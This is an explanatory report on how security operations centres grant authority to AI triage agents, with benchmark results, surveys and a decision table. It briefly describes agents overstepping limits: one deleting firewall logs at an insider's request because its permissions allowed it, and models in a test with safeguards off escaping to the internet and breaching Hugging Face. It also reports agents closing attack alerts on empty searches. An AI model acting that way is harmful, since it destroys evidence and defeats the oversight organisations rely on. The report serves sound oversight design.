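# Supervising AI Agents in Security Operations Centres: Alert Verdicts, Escalation and Responsibility

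## Security operations centres and the agents working in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, along with its tools, that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Large organisations often run their own. Others hire a managed provider, an outside company that does the same work for many customers. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research organisation, lists incident handling first among a SOC's functions, which also include threat intelligence, hunting for hidden intruders and managing known weaknesses.

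Most of the day's work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. Alerts arrive in the thousands and few result from an attack, so SOCs divide the work into tiers. Tier-1 analysts, typically junior, perform triage, deciding whether to close each alert or escalate it to someone more senior. Tiers 2 and 3 investigate the escalated cases further and deal with the customer and the repair. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), a study at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, describes this arrangement.

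Job titles vary between SOCs. For *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a managed security provider. A "SOC Analyst I" there checks the reputation of internet addresses, writes up incidents and tunes noisy rules. A "SOC Analyst II" does forensics and reviews the junior analysts' work, and senior analysts reverse-engineer malware. Many teams are too small to have these levels. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues describes the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has nine members, a common size.

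### One alert, from rule to closed ticket

Suppose an accountant who works in Manchester signs in to her email from Lisbon at 06:40. The email service logs the sign-in. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects this record and others from firewalls, laptops and cloud services. ACSC's *What is SIEM?*, a page from Australia's cyber security agency, explains that the data would otherwise be scattered and very hard to analyse. The SIEM runs a detection rule, roughly "sign-in from a country where this account has not appeared in 90 days". The record matches, so the SIEM raises an alert, and a ticket opens where everyone who works on the case will record what they did.

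Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software may work on the ticket before anyone reads it. SOAR runs playbooks, which are fixed procedures that, according to the official guidance quoted in SecurityWeek, "determine automatic actions". A playbook for this rule might look up the Lisbon address in a reputation service and paste the result into the ticket.

Then a tier-1 analyst opens it. Kersten and colleagues sort the information analysts look for into four kinds. Their study concerned network alerts, but the list fits a login reasonably well. The analyst first checks relevance, and finds that the account is active and belongs to a customer whose logins the SOC monitors. She looks for additional alerts on the same account or from the same address, and finds none. For context, she pulls a month of sign-ins, which all came from Manchester on one laptop. This morning's came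 from the same laptop, and the accountant confirmed it on her phone. The endpoint tool, software on each machine that records which programs ran and can cut the machine off from the network, shows nothing unusual. The accountant's calendar lists a conference in Lisbon. Last, the analyst looks for evidence of an attack, such as a new rule forwarding the accountant's mail elsewhere, a changed password or a bulk download, and finds none. She writes two lines of justification and closes the ticket.

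Here the rule matched exactly the pattern its author wanted, but the activity was legitimate. Practitioners call this a benign trigger. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. In the Illinois data, benign triggers made up 49% of alerts. Closing one takes local knowledge, such as the calendar entry, which an analyst at a managed provider may lack. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) designed *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, a system for prioritising alerts, partly to ease the problem of limited visibility into customers' business processes.

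Analysts also differ from one another. Much of their work relies on tacit knowledge, and written playbooks go out of date. When Kersten and colleagues had ten tier-1 analysts classify alerts from a pool of 200, those who followed a prescribed four-stage process were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert accurately than those who worked in their own way. The experiment was small and covered only one SOC, but it is a reason to be careful about judging an agent's verdicts by whether they match an analyst's.

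### The same alert in an agent's hands

A triage agent is a program built around a language model. The program gives the model the alert and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model picks, feeds the result back, and repeats until the model returns a verdict. The tools are mostly searches. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called ALERT-BENCH. An agent in it can fetch related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the security records, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes and rare combinations.

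Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the manual for a commercial product, describes the steps the agent takes to investigate an alert. By default, the agent waits five minutes after the alert so that late records can arrive. It makes a first assessment and stops there if the risk looks low. Otherwise, it checks whether threat intelligence lists the address as malicious, when the address first appeared in the organisation's records, and what else happened on the network. It then looks for gaps in this information and plans further searches to fill them. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

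For the Lisbon login, an agent might first search the account's recent sign-ins, find the familiar laptop, and search that laptop's activity. Without being told to by an analyst, it might then search for other accounts at the same address and find two of the accountant's colleagues there, which points to a work trip. The case it writes would contain the parts that Google's product provides: a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, a summary of how it reached that disposition, a timeline, and suggested next steps, such as confirming the trip with the accountant's manager.

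This easy case already shows two weaknesses. First, unless someone has connected the agent to the calendar, it must either escalate the alert or close it on circumstantial evidence, and a thief with both the laptop and the phone would have left the same sign-in records. Second, an empty search result is ambiguous. A search for new forwarding rules may return nothing because no such rule exists, because the agent searched the wrong hour, or because the SIEM never collected those records. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents closed attack-related alerts far more often when their searches had returned nothing, apparently treating an empty result as evidence that no attack had occurred.

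### Four kinds of automation under one label

Vendors use the word "agentic" much more broadly than this. *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience*, a post by the security software company Elastic, describes an "Agentic SOC" in which analysts question a chatbot about open alerts, machine learning picks out anomalies, predefined workflows create cases, and the system isolates a vulnerable machine before an analyst has read the notification. These are different kinds of automation that fail in different ways, so it is useful to distinguish them.

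Fixed playbooks are the oldest kind of automation. A person writes the steps in advance, and the software carries them out the same way every time. For the Lisbon login, a playbook would look up the address but do nothing its author hadn't foreseen. Playbooks can still act without human approval. Since 2020, a router at the Illinois SOC has blocked the addresses behind some kinds of alert in real time.

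Machine-learning scores rank or label alerts. A model trained on past activity might score the Lisbon login 0.8 for unusualness. The analysis can be sophisticated and may use plenty of context, but as Tsegai and colleagues point out, the designers set the procedure in advance. The system therefore does not examine the laptop in response to the 0.8 score.

Chat assistants answer what an analyst asks. In the eSentire study, for example, 45 analysts put 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4 through a browser window between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or to the SOC's own systems. Analysts mostly asked it to explain a command they had pasted in or to improve their wording, and they reached the verdicts themselves. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* calls such tools "assisted" and contrasts them with agents that gather evidence and deliver a verdict.

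Agents choose their own next step. Some can only search and write, while operator-style agents also use tools and consoles, and may be able to close tickets, change settings or disable accounts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems on five levels, from a single fixed response (level 0) through preset use of tools (level 2) to continuous planning and learning (level 4), and links higher levels to higher risk. The scale is useful, but it mainly measures freedom to plan, which is separate from power to act. A simple playbook with the right permission can take a server offline, which an agent with read-only access cannot do however freely it plans.

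Many agents now run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. In triage, such a model can compare possible explanations (a trip, a stolen password, a VPN that makes traffic appear to come from Portugal), work out which record would distinguish them, and adjust its investigation once it has that record. However, the SIEM may not hold the record, the agent may search for the wrong thing, or its conclusion may not follow from the evidence. A fluent rationale doesn't rule out these failures, because a model can write one with little evidence.

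More computation does not necessarily improve verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues compared five ways of organising an investigation on the same model. The simplest, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, gave the best results and used about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert. Having the model question and revise its own answer took about 33,000 tokens and gave the worst results. The model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, is not a reasoning model, and the extra steps came from prompts. The result may not hold for current reasoning models, but it is a reason not to pay for longer deliberation on the assumption that it will improve verdicts.

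### What three commercial agents may do

Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent inside Defender, its security suite. The agent can classify supported alerts, resolve those it judges to be false positives, and leave the rest open for an analyst. For identity and cloud alerts, it needs read access to security data and the stronger "Alerts (manage)" permission. For email alerts, it is also allowed to read messages. None of these permissions covers response actions such as isolating a machine. As of May 2026, the email version was generally available, and the identity and cloud versions were in preview. The identity version covered three types of alert, which did not include a plain login from a new country.

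Google's agent may start on its own when a supported alert appears. The four tools in its manual (searches, threat-intelligence lookups, command-line analysis and reconstruction of which program started which) all gather or interpret evidence. Its role may be wider, since TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, reporting a Google post of June 2026, says the agent also supports closing alerts and remediation, with analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". A customer would want to know which actions those are.

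By default, CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI agents may only produce information, summaries and recommendations, according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. Customers decide whether to escalate or close an alert based on a verdict. They can also configure actions to run automatically or to wait for a person's approval, so an outsider can learn very little from the product's name about what it may do in a given SOC.

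### Two errors, one of them silent

A triage agent can go wrong in two ways: it can close an alert that came from an attack, or escalate one that did not. (The term "false positive" causes confusion here. In Microsoft's product it labels an alert that turned out harmless. In a test of an agent it means a harmless alert that the agent escalated.)

Needless escalations are easy to count because an analyst investigates each case and marks it harmless. Wrongly closed attacks are harder to count because a closed alert may get no further review, and its ticket looks like those of correctly closed alerts. The SOC learns of the mistake only if someone reopens closed alerts to check them or the attack surfaces some other way, such as through a ransom note. Analysts will therefore complain mostly about needless escalations, and an agent adjusted in response to those complaints will tend to close more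 alerts.

People also disregard genuine alerts. Yang and colleagues cite the breach of the American retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts before the attack and the SOC did not heed them.

### Why accuracy misleads

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attack-related. The base rate, the share of alerts that are attack-related before anyone investigates, is therefore 0.1%. An agent that closed every alert unread would be right about 9,990 of them, making it 99.9% accurate, but it would miss every attack.

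Compare a more useful agent that escalates 9 of the 10 attack-related alerts along with 200 harmless ones:

| | Closes everything | Useful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts escalated | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 99.9% | 97.99% |
| Recall (share of attack-related alerts escalated) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of escalated alerts that are attack-related) | undefined | 4.3% |
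| Share of closures that are right | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The agent that closes every alert is useless, yet it has the higher accuracy. The share of closures that are correct differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between the two agents, so a vendor could quote an impressive figure for either. Recall separates them clearly, since the miss rate (the complement of recall) is 100% for the agent that closes everything and 10% for the other. But the second agent has low precision, and analysts at this SOC would open 209 cases a day to find 9 that matter.

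A published accuracy figure means little without the base rate of attacks. CrowdStrike advertises "decision accuracy" above 98% for its triage agent and explains in a footnote that this is how often the agent agrees with the company's own expert analysts. A reader who does not know how many of the detections the agent triaged were attacks cannot work out how many attacks it missed.

Real base rates vary enormously, partly because definitions of "attack-related" differ. Yang and colleagues counted 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day in Illinois and could tie only 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks, a tenth of the invented SOC's rate. At least another 27% came from failed attacks, and a SOC that included those would have a base rate thousands of times higher. In ALERT-BENCH, which counts reconnaissance such as scanning a website for weak points, 225 of the 1,247 test alerts (18%) are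 attack-related, so closing every alert would score only 82%.

A single attack can also produce many alerts or none. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server in Illinois and used it to try logins on outside machines, and those attempts alone produced 1,069 alerts. An agent could have closed most of them and still caught the intrusion by escalating one. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data, 4 were undetectable from network alerts, so a triage agent would have had no alert to escalate. The invented SOC leaves out both complications and counts each of its 10 alerts separately, which overstates the harm of missing one alert when several come from the same attack.

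## Deciding what an agent may do without a person

The useful agent at the invented SOC closes 9,791 alerts a day and escalates 209. Before it goes live, someone has to decide which of those verdicts take effect without a person, and whether the agent may also act on machines and accounts. One investigation contains several decisions, and a mistake in each does a different kind of harm, so a SOC does better to list the decisions and grant authority for each one separately than to settle the question once for the whole product.

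### The decisions inside one investigation

Gathering evidence is mostly harmless. An agent that pulls a month of the accountant's sign-in records changes nothing. But some lookups reach outside the organisation. An agent that uploads an email attachment to a public malware scanner may expose a confidential contract, and opening a suspicious link can show the attacker that somebody is investigating. The list therefore has separate entries for reading internal records and sending material outside.

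If an agent wrongly raises an alert's severity, the alert moves up the queue and an analyst reads a minor case sooner than she needed to. Lowering an alert's severity is more like closing it, because in a busy SOC nobody may reach the bottom of the queue. Escalating takes some of an analyst's time, and she can reverse it by closing the case.

Closing an alert ends the work on it. Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network, which stops an intruder from moving to other machines but also stops the machine's owner from working. Disabling an account locks out its user, which may be an employee, an attacker with the employee's password, or software such as the payroll system.

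The list also has to cover actions nobody intends the agent to take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies in five countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A SOC agent that can delete logs or widen its own access needs an entry for each action, even if the entry simply prohibits it.

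### Four tests for each decision

One test is whether someone would notice a mistake and reverse it before it did much harm. By this test, isolating a laptop is easier to undo than closing an alert. When an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner rings the help desk within minutes and the SOC reconnects it. When an agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, anyone can reopen the ticket, but nobody may have a reason to until the damage appears.

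Another factor is how many people or systems the decision affects, which depends on the target at least as much as on the action. Isolating a laptop stops one person's work, while isolating a file server may stop a whole office. Repeating an action also widens its effect, even when each instance is easy to reverse. An agent that mistakes a faulty software update for malware could isolate 400 laptops in ten minutes.

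The remaining tests, how good the evidence is and how fast the action must happen, are best weighed together. Let p be the probability that the case is a real attack, C the cost of acting on a harmless case, and S what the SOC saves by acting at once instead of waiting for an analyst's approval. Acting alone is worthwhile when

p × S > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + S).

S covers only the head start, because the analyst would isolate the machine anyway once she had read the case.

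Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop wastes 2 hours of work, and that the head start saves 20 hours of repair in a real attack. The agent should then act alone when p, the probability of a real attack, is above 2/22, or about 9%. For a file server with 200 users, a wrong isolation might waste 400 hours and the head start might save 100, so the threshold is 80%. Only 4.3% of the cases the agent escalates are attack-related. That rate justifies showing them to an analyst, but it is below the 9% needed to isolate even a laptop. To act alone, the agent would need stronger evidence, such as a report from the endpoint tool that a known ransomware program has started to encrypt files. The agent's stated confidence should not count as such evidence until the SOC has measured how often the agent is right at that level of confidence.

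These costs are guesses, and a real SOC would have to estimate its own, but the calculation shows why an agent's authority can reasonably vary with the hour. If an analyst on duty approves requests within a minute, S is small and the bar is high. At 3 a.m., when the only person on call is asleep, S is much larger.

An agent can also be too slow for actions that have to happen within seconds. Google's agent, for example, has a default five-minute wait. Such actions should be in a fixed playbook, whatever authority the agent has.

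### The grants at the invented SOC

The table applies the tests to the invented SOC, assuming that analysts are on duty by day and one is on call at night.

| Decision | Would someone notice and undo a mistake? | What a mistake affects | Evidence needed | Urgency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal records | Little to undo | Staff privacy, search costs | Any alert | Minutes | Agent alone |
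| Send a file or link to an outside service | No, disclosure is permanent | Whoever the file concerns | Internal records cannot settle the case | Minutes to hours | Analyst approves |
| Raise severity | Yes, when an analyst reads the case | Order of the queue | Any sign of an attack | Minutes | Agent alone |
| Escalate | Yes, the analyst closes it | Some analyst time | Reasonable doubt | Minutes | Agent alone |
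| Close or lower severity: familiar alert types, ordinary accounts | Rarely, unless analysts check closures | Possibly the whole organisation | Positive evidence of a harmless cause | None | Agent alone once tested; analysts check a sample |
| Close or lower severity: administrators, servers, new alert types | Rarely | Possibly the whole organisation | The same, plus an analyst's reading | None | Analyst decides |
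| Isolate a laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person | Strong, such as active ransomware | Minutes | Agent alone at night; analyst approves by day |
| Isolate a server | Yes, within minutes | Up to 200 people | Very strong | Minutes | Analyst approves |
| Disable an employee's account | Yes, at her next sign-in | One person | Strong, such as an odd login followed by a new mail-forwarding rule | Minutes | Agent alone at night; analyst approves by day |
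| Disable an administrator's or software account | Perhaps not until a service fails | Many systems, hard to predict | Very strong, and checked with the account's owner | Minutes | Analyst approves |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | No | Every later investigation | None is enough | None | Never |

In principle, the formula would let the agent isolate a server whenever p exceeds 80%. The table still requires an analyst because a new agent has no track record, so the SOC can't tell whether the agent is right 80% of the time or 50% of the time when it reports a p of 80%.

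A harmless alert can stay open until morning without hurting anyone, so closing is never urgent, and the only reason to let an agent close alerts alone is the labour it saves. Closing also requires specific evidence. For the Lisbon login, the conference in the accountant's calendar would count, but an empty search would not, because agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed attack-related alerts after finding nothing.

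Another organisation would fill in the table differently. A hospital might want approval even for laptops, since one could be running bedside equipment. In each organisation, the permissions on the agent's account must match the table, as the firewall-log scenario shows.

### What a single autonomy level hides

Surveys and vendors often reduce all this to a single level of autonomy. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, uses four levels in its 2026 survey of security professionals. At "none", AI plays no role in decisions. At "low" it only recommends, at "medium" it acts with human approval, and at "high" it can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions".

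The invented SOC would have to answer "high" because its agent may isolate a laptop at night, but that answer would hide the fact that an analyst approves every server isolation. Another SOC's agent might close 9,791 alerts a day without a person reading them, and never touch a machine. That SOC's manager might well answer "low", thinking of "action" as something done to computers, although nobody looks at 98% of the agent's decisions. The scale does not rate alert closure separately, and neither does the five-level scale of Lazer and colleagues, which grades an agent's freedom to plan.

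The joint guidance sets the level by action instead. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before acting. For high-stakes actions, they recommend that a person also approve. This is much closer to the table, though a SOC should be careful with the moderate tier. Two agents built on the same model and reading the same incomplete records are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a second analyst's opinion.

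### What practitioners hand over

In 2023–24, the analysts in the eSentire study had a chat model but no agent. About 31% of their queries concerned commands and 22% drafting or editing text. They asked for a verdict, with questions like "is this malicious?", in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts want evidence from a model and prefer to make the decision themselves.

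A simpler explanation is that the model had little on which to base a verdict, because it had no access to the SOC's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The analysts were also volunteers, and one of them wrote about 600 of the 3,090 queries. The study is a useful record of how analysts worked with a chat model, but it is weak evidence of what they would delegate to an agent that investigates for itself.

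Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, cover a wider range of tools. They searched cybersecurity forums on Reddit and coded 892 relevant posts written between December 2022 and September 2025. Uses came up in 325 of the posts, and some posts mentioned several:

| Use | Posts |
|---|---|
| Triage and incident response | 139 |
| Scripts and search queries | 88 |
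| Reports and documentation | 84 |
| Threat analysis | 54 |
| Explaining concepts and finding information | 53 |
| Training, compliance and other | 18 |

In triage and response, posters most often described using a model for decision support. They gave it logs or a timeline, discussed what might have happened, and made the decision themselves. Pipelines in which the model triages and a person approves were less common. Nath and colleagues give no count for either arrangement, but report full autonomy in 5 posts. In one, a self-described chief information security officer reported a system that isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts by itself.

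Posts about tools that people had adopted leaned further towards low-risk work. Of these, 28% concerned scripts and queries, 26% reports, and 18% triage and incident response. Opinions on autonomy were mostly unfavourable, with 41 negative mentions and 6 positive.

The count of five posts may understate how much people delegate. Nath and colleagues include under human-in-the-loop triage a team whose model assesses noisy, low-impact alerts and flags only the outliers for a person. No person appears to see the rest, so under the definitions in the table above, that team has given the model full authority to close them.

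The forum data has other limits. Nobody verified the posters' jobs, and 863 of the 892 posts came from a single forum. The counts are of posts, not people or SOCs. Nath and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than other practitioners, so the posts may exaggerate how familiar the profession is with these tools. The data ends in September 2025, before the release of the current models and many current products.

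The Darktrace survey is the most direct evidence for 2026. Among all respondents, 14% rated the autonomy of AI in their SOC "high", 70% "medium", 13% "low" and 2% "none". Darktrace reports that 18% of executives chose "high", but the breakdown by role in its *Cybersecurity Operations* shows that only 9% of threat analysts did, and that 27% of them chose "low". The company suspects that leaders overestimate what they have deployed. That is plausible, but the executives and analysts may work for different organisations, and an analyst may not see every automatic action.

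A second survey makes the 70% look doubtful. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 SOC practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The others mostly use them individually, with little governance or consistent checking. It is hard to see how 84% of SOCs could let AI act, with or without approval, if only about a third have a defined workflow for it. However, the two surveys drew on different people, and Darktrace's question covers any kind of AI, including older machine-learning tools that have blocked traffic for years.

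The SANS data also suggests that many SOCs have never decided for themselves what an agent may do without a person. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, the most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's tool without customising it. In those SOCs, the agent probably has whatever authority the vendor set by default.

### More autonomy or less

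The main argument for giving agents more autonomy is that people cannot read all the alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. The SANS Institute, which published the paper, cites its example of 4,500 alerts a day, which would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts at 10 minutes per alert. At the same rate, the invented SOC's 10,000 alerts a day would need 208. TandemTrace, which sells an AI analyst, sponsored the paper, but the arithmetic is correct.

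Most SOCs are smaller than this. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor's survey, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day. Two analysts could handle that load at 10 minutes per alert, but a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes in the same survey, which would require more than nine analysts. The 18% of SOCs with fewer than five analysts would have to skimp on investigations even at this modest load.

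If nobody would have read an alert, an agent that reads it and escalates a few can hardly make matters worse. This is a strong argument for letting agents investigate every alert, but a weaker one for letting them close every alert. It covers only the alerts that people would have ignored, and an agent with general authority to close alerts will also close ones that an analyst would have read. A closed ticket, unlike an unread one, also records a judgement that a later investigator may trust. Staffing may change too. One of the Reddit posters described a company that dismissed all eight of its tier-1 analysts after playbooks took over nearly everything, and later gave the remaining task, phishing, to an AI tool.

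The joint guidance advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them with an agent. If a detection rule produces 2,000 harmless alerts a day, rewriting the rule may save more work than having an agent close them, and the SOC can test the new rule against old attacks.

The other argument for autonomy is speed, because an attacker can keep going while an agent waits for the on-call analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and build tools, which leaves defenders less time to respond. A notice from the agency (2026) gives an example from July. During an OpenAI test with some safeguards switched off, AI models exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers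 use.

But the speed of attacks only supports letting an agent contain them, because a fast attacker doesn't make it urgent to close alerts. Fast containment doesn't always need an agent either. At the Illinois SOC, for example, a router blocks addresses. Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. An intruder who knows that certain activity gets a server isolated could imitate that activity to take the server offline, which is another reason to keep servers and laptops in separate rows.

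Practitioners' most common objection is that the verdicts are unreliable. Of 58 mentions of reliability in the Reddit data, 55 were negative. Posters complained of models that invented evidence for a wrong conclusion or gave different answers to the same question. Nath and colleagues conclude that reliability limits how much autonomy an agent can have.

Some of this is out of date, because many of the posts concern general-purpose chatbots that have since been replaced. Practitioners also praised the tools' capabilities more often than they criticised them (174 mentions to 97), and 18 posts credited the tools with accurate classification or removing false positives. The Eindhoven experiment found that human analysts make mistakes too, so an agent should be compared with the analyst who would otherwise have handled the alert. The objection still mostly holds when agents close alerts, though,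 because a poster who praises an agent for removing false positives would rarely know if it had also dismissed a real attack.

The other objection is that checking an agent can take more work than it saves. One poster's SOC replaced its SOAR playbooks with a language-model workflow and then spent nearly four times as much effort correcting it as handling incidents. Only 10 posts described such overheads, and others reported the opposite. A senior analyst said average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under 2 in a team that did not let the model take any action. In Prophet Security's figures, 72% of teams already using AI say it has cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of those that built their own tools have scrapped or replaced them.

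Some decisions take longer to check than others. An analyst can confirm in seconds that a sign-in record matches the agent's claim, but she may have to repeat the whole investigation to confirm that the agent missed nothing. This objection is therefore a reason to let the agent work alone where mistakes do little harm and to have analysts check the closures and containment actions where mistakes are serious, rather than to reduce autonomy everywhere.

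### What government agencies ask for

CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the American National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should increase agents' autonomy in stages and evaluate them continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw it. An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and escalate to a person.

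The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed adds that actions that are hard to reverse also need approval, and that a request to delete logs should be quarantined until a human reviewer approves it. The table's rows on outside services and log deletion are at least as strict.

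Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out most SOC agents. Security logs and employees' email are sensitive, and deciding that an alert is harmless is not obviously low-risk. Yet one of the co-authors plainly expects SOCs to use AI for triage. The Australian guide to cyber defence includes a scenario in which a SOC platform ranks alerts for analysts and the organisation gradually trusts it to suppress false positives. The guide also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". One reasonable way to reconcile the documents is to judge risk separately for each decision, so that an agent may search and escalate freely but may not reset a server without approval.

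It is still unclear whether closing an alert counts as "state-changing", because it changes only the state of a ticket. Closure resembles none of the agencies' three examples of serious errors, and the triage scenario mentions no check on the alerts that the platform suppresses. If a SOC required approval only for actions like those in the examples, an analyst would have to approve every server reset while the agent closed thousands of alerts a day without review.

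## Testing an agent before its verdicts count

The hypothetical SOC will let its agent close familiar types of alert alone once the agent has passed a test. The test has to measure how often the agent closes alerts caused by real attacks and how many harmless alerts it sends to analysts. These measurements need different test data. A SOC receives thousands of harmless alerts on an ordinary day, but attacks are so rare that it has to search its records for them or stage them. A thorough test therefore uses the SOC's own past alerts, then replayed attacks, and finally shadow mode, in which the agent investigates live alerts but its verdicts have no effect.

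### Past alerts and their labels

The SOC can start with its ticket archive, taking a few thousand closed tickets, hiding the outcomes and having the agent investigate the alerts again. The agent should see only what an analyst could have seen at the time. If it can read the analyst's notes, or a threat-intelligence report published a week after the alert, it can look up the answer instead of working it out. The SIEM must also still hold the surrounding records. If it deletes logs after 90 days, searches for records of an older alert will find nothing, and the agent's score will partly depend on how long logs are kept.

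Each ticket already carries an analyst's verdict, so it is easy to score an agent by how often it agrees. CrowdStrike's advertised accuracy of more than 98% measures this kind of agreement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also took analysts' verdicts from working SOCs as the correct answers. It reports a false-positive rate of 24.9% for a single model using tools and 14.2% for a system that splits the work among several specialised agents. Its results table omits recall, so a reader can't tell how many attacks either version closed as false alarms.

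Even a recall figure would have covered only the attacks that the analysts recognised. Suppose the invented SOC received 300 attack-related alerts last month, and its analysts escalated 255 of them and closed the other 45. Agent A repeats all the analysts' verdicts, so it escalates 255 alerts. Agent B escalates 250 of those 255, plus 40 of the 45 that the analysts missed, for a total of 290. However, agent A gets a perfect score when the agents are scored against the analysts' tickets, while agent B is marked as having 5 misses and 40 false escalations.

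Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which tests an investigation agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), states that analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks. The example's 85% comes from this range, which the paper attributes to "SOC operational data" without citing a study.

A SOC can correct some of the labels by having senior analysts re-examine every ticket on which the agent and the original analyst disagree, without knowing which verdict came from which. They should also re-examine a random sample of the closures on which both agreed, because both may have missed the same attack. Incidents discovered later are especially valuable because the SOC can trace them back to alerts it closed at the time. Some doubt will remain. The five AWS engineers who labelled the SIR-Bench cases had three to eight years of incident response experience,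 and their triage verdicts matched 94.2% of the time. A one-point difference between two products on such labels therefore means very little.

### Replayed attacks

When a SOC stages an attack itself, it knows the correct verdict without relying on anyone's past judgement. Begimher and colleagues started from 129 patterns in AWS's incident records. For each pattern, their software set up a cloud account with ordinary servers and storage, then carried out the attack's steps, such as logging in with leaked keys and copying files, from a machine outside the account. A language model produced variations, and engineers rejected about 15% of them as unrealistic or because they had too little evidence. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases, many of them legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack.

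When the original incident was a false alarm, the team staged a real attack in the same environment. A SOC could usefully do the same, because an agent that has only learned to treat alerts from a certain server as harmless will fail the staged version.

The AWS agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases (26.6%). The breakdown by type of attack adds up to about 100 false escalations, so the true rate of false escalation may be somewhat higher. Begimher and colleagues also checked what evidence the agent had found. In the attack cases, it reported only 41.9% of the facts an investigator would have had to search for. An agent can reach the right verdict while missing much of the evidence, so a SOC that grades only verdicts won't notice when a correct verdict was a guess.

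The number of staged attacks matters too. If an agent catches all of 59 separate attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. If it misses one, the same confidence requires 93 attacks. Lazer and colleagues report perfect precision and recall for a triage agent tested on six synthetic alerts. A simple set of rules scored a recall of 0.75 on the same alerts, so four of the six were attacks. An agent that misses 40% of attacks would catch all four about one time in eight.

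### Five ways to investigate, and what each missed

ALERT-BENCH is the most informative published test of triage agents because the agent has to find its own evidence. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a live SIEM. The agent started with a single alert and chose what to search for. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. GPT-4.1 investigated each alert in five ways, for a total of 6,235 investigations. The table gives the misses, some calculated from the published rates.

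| Method | How the model investigates | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Picks each search after reading the last result, up to five | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
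| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 158 (70.2%) |

All five methods missed many attacks, and two of them, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, also escalated many harmless alerts. Tsegai and colleagues read the records of the searches and found three recurring behaviours that led to the missed attacks.

The agents treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 30.3% of attack alerts when its searches returned at least one record, and 98.6% when they returned nothing. Across all five methods, agents closed the alert in 1,148 investigations without seeing a single record, and 211 of those alerts (18%) came from the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole test, so an alert that an agent closed after finding nothing was as likely to be an attack as one drawn at random.

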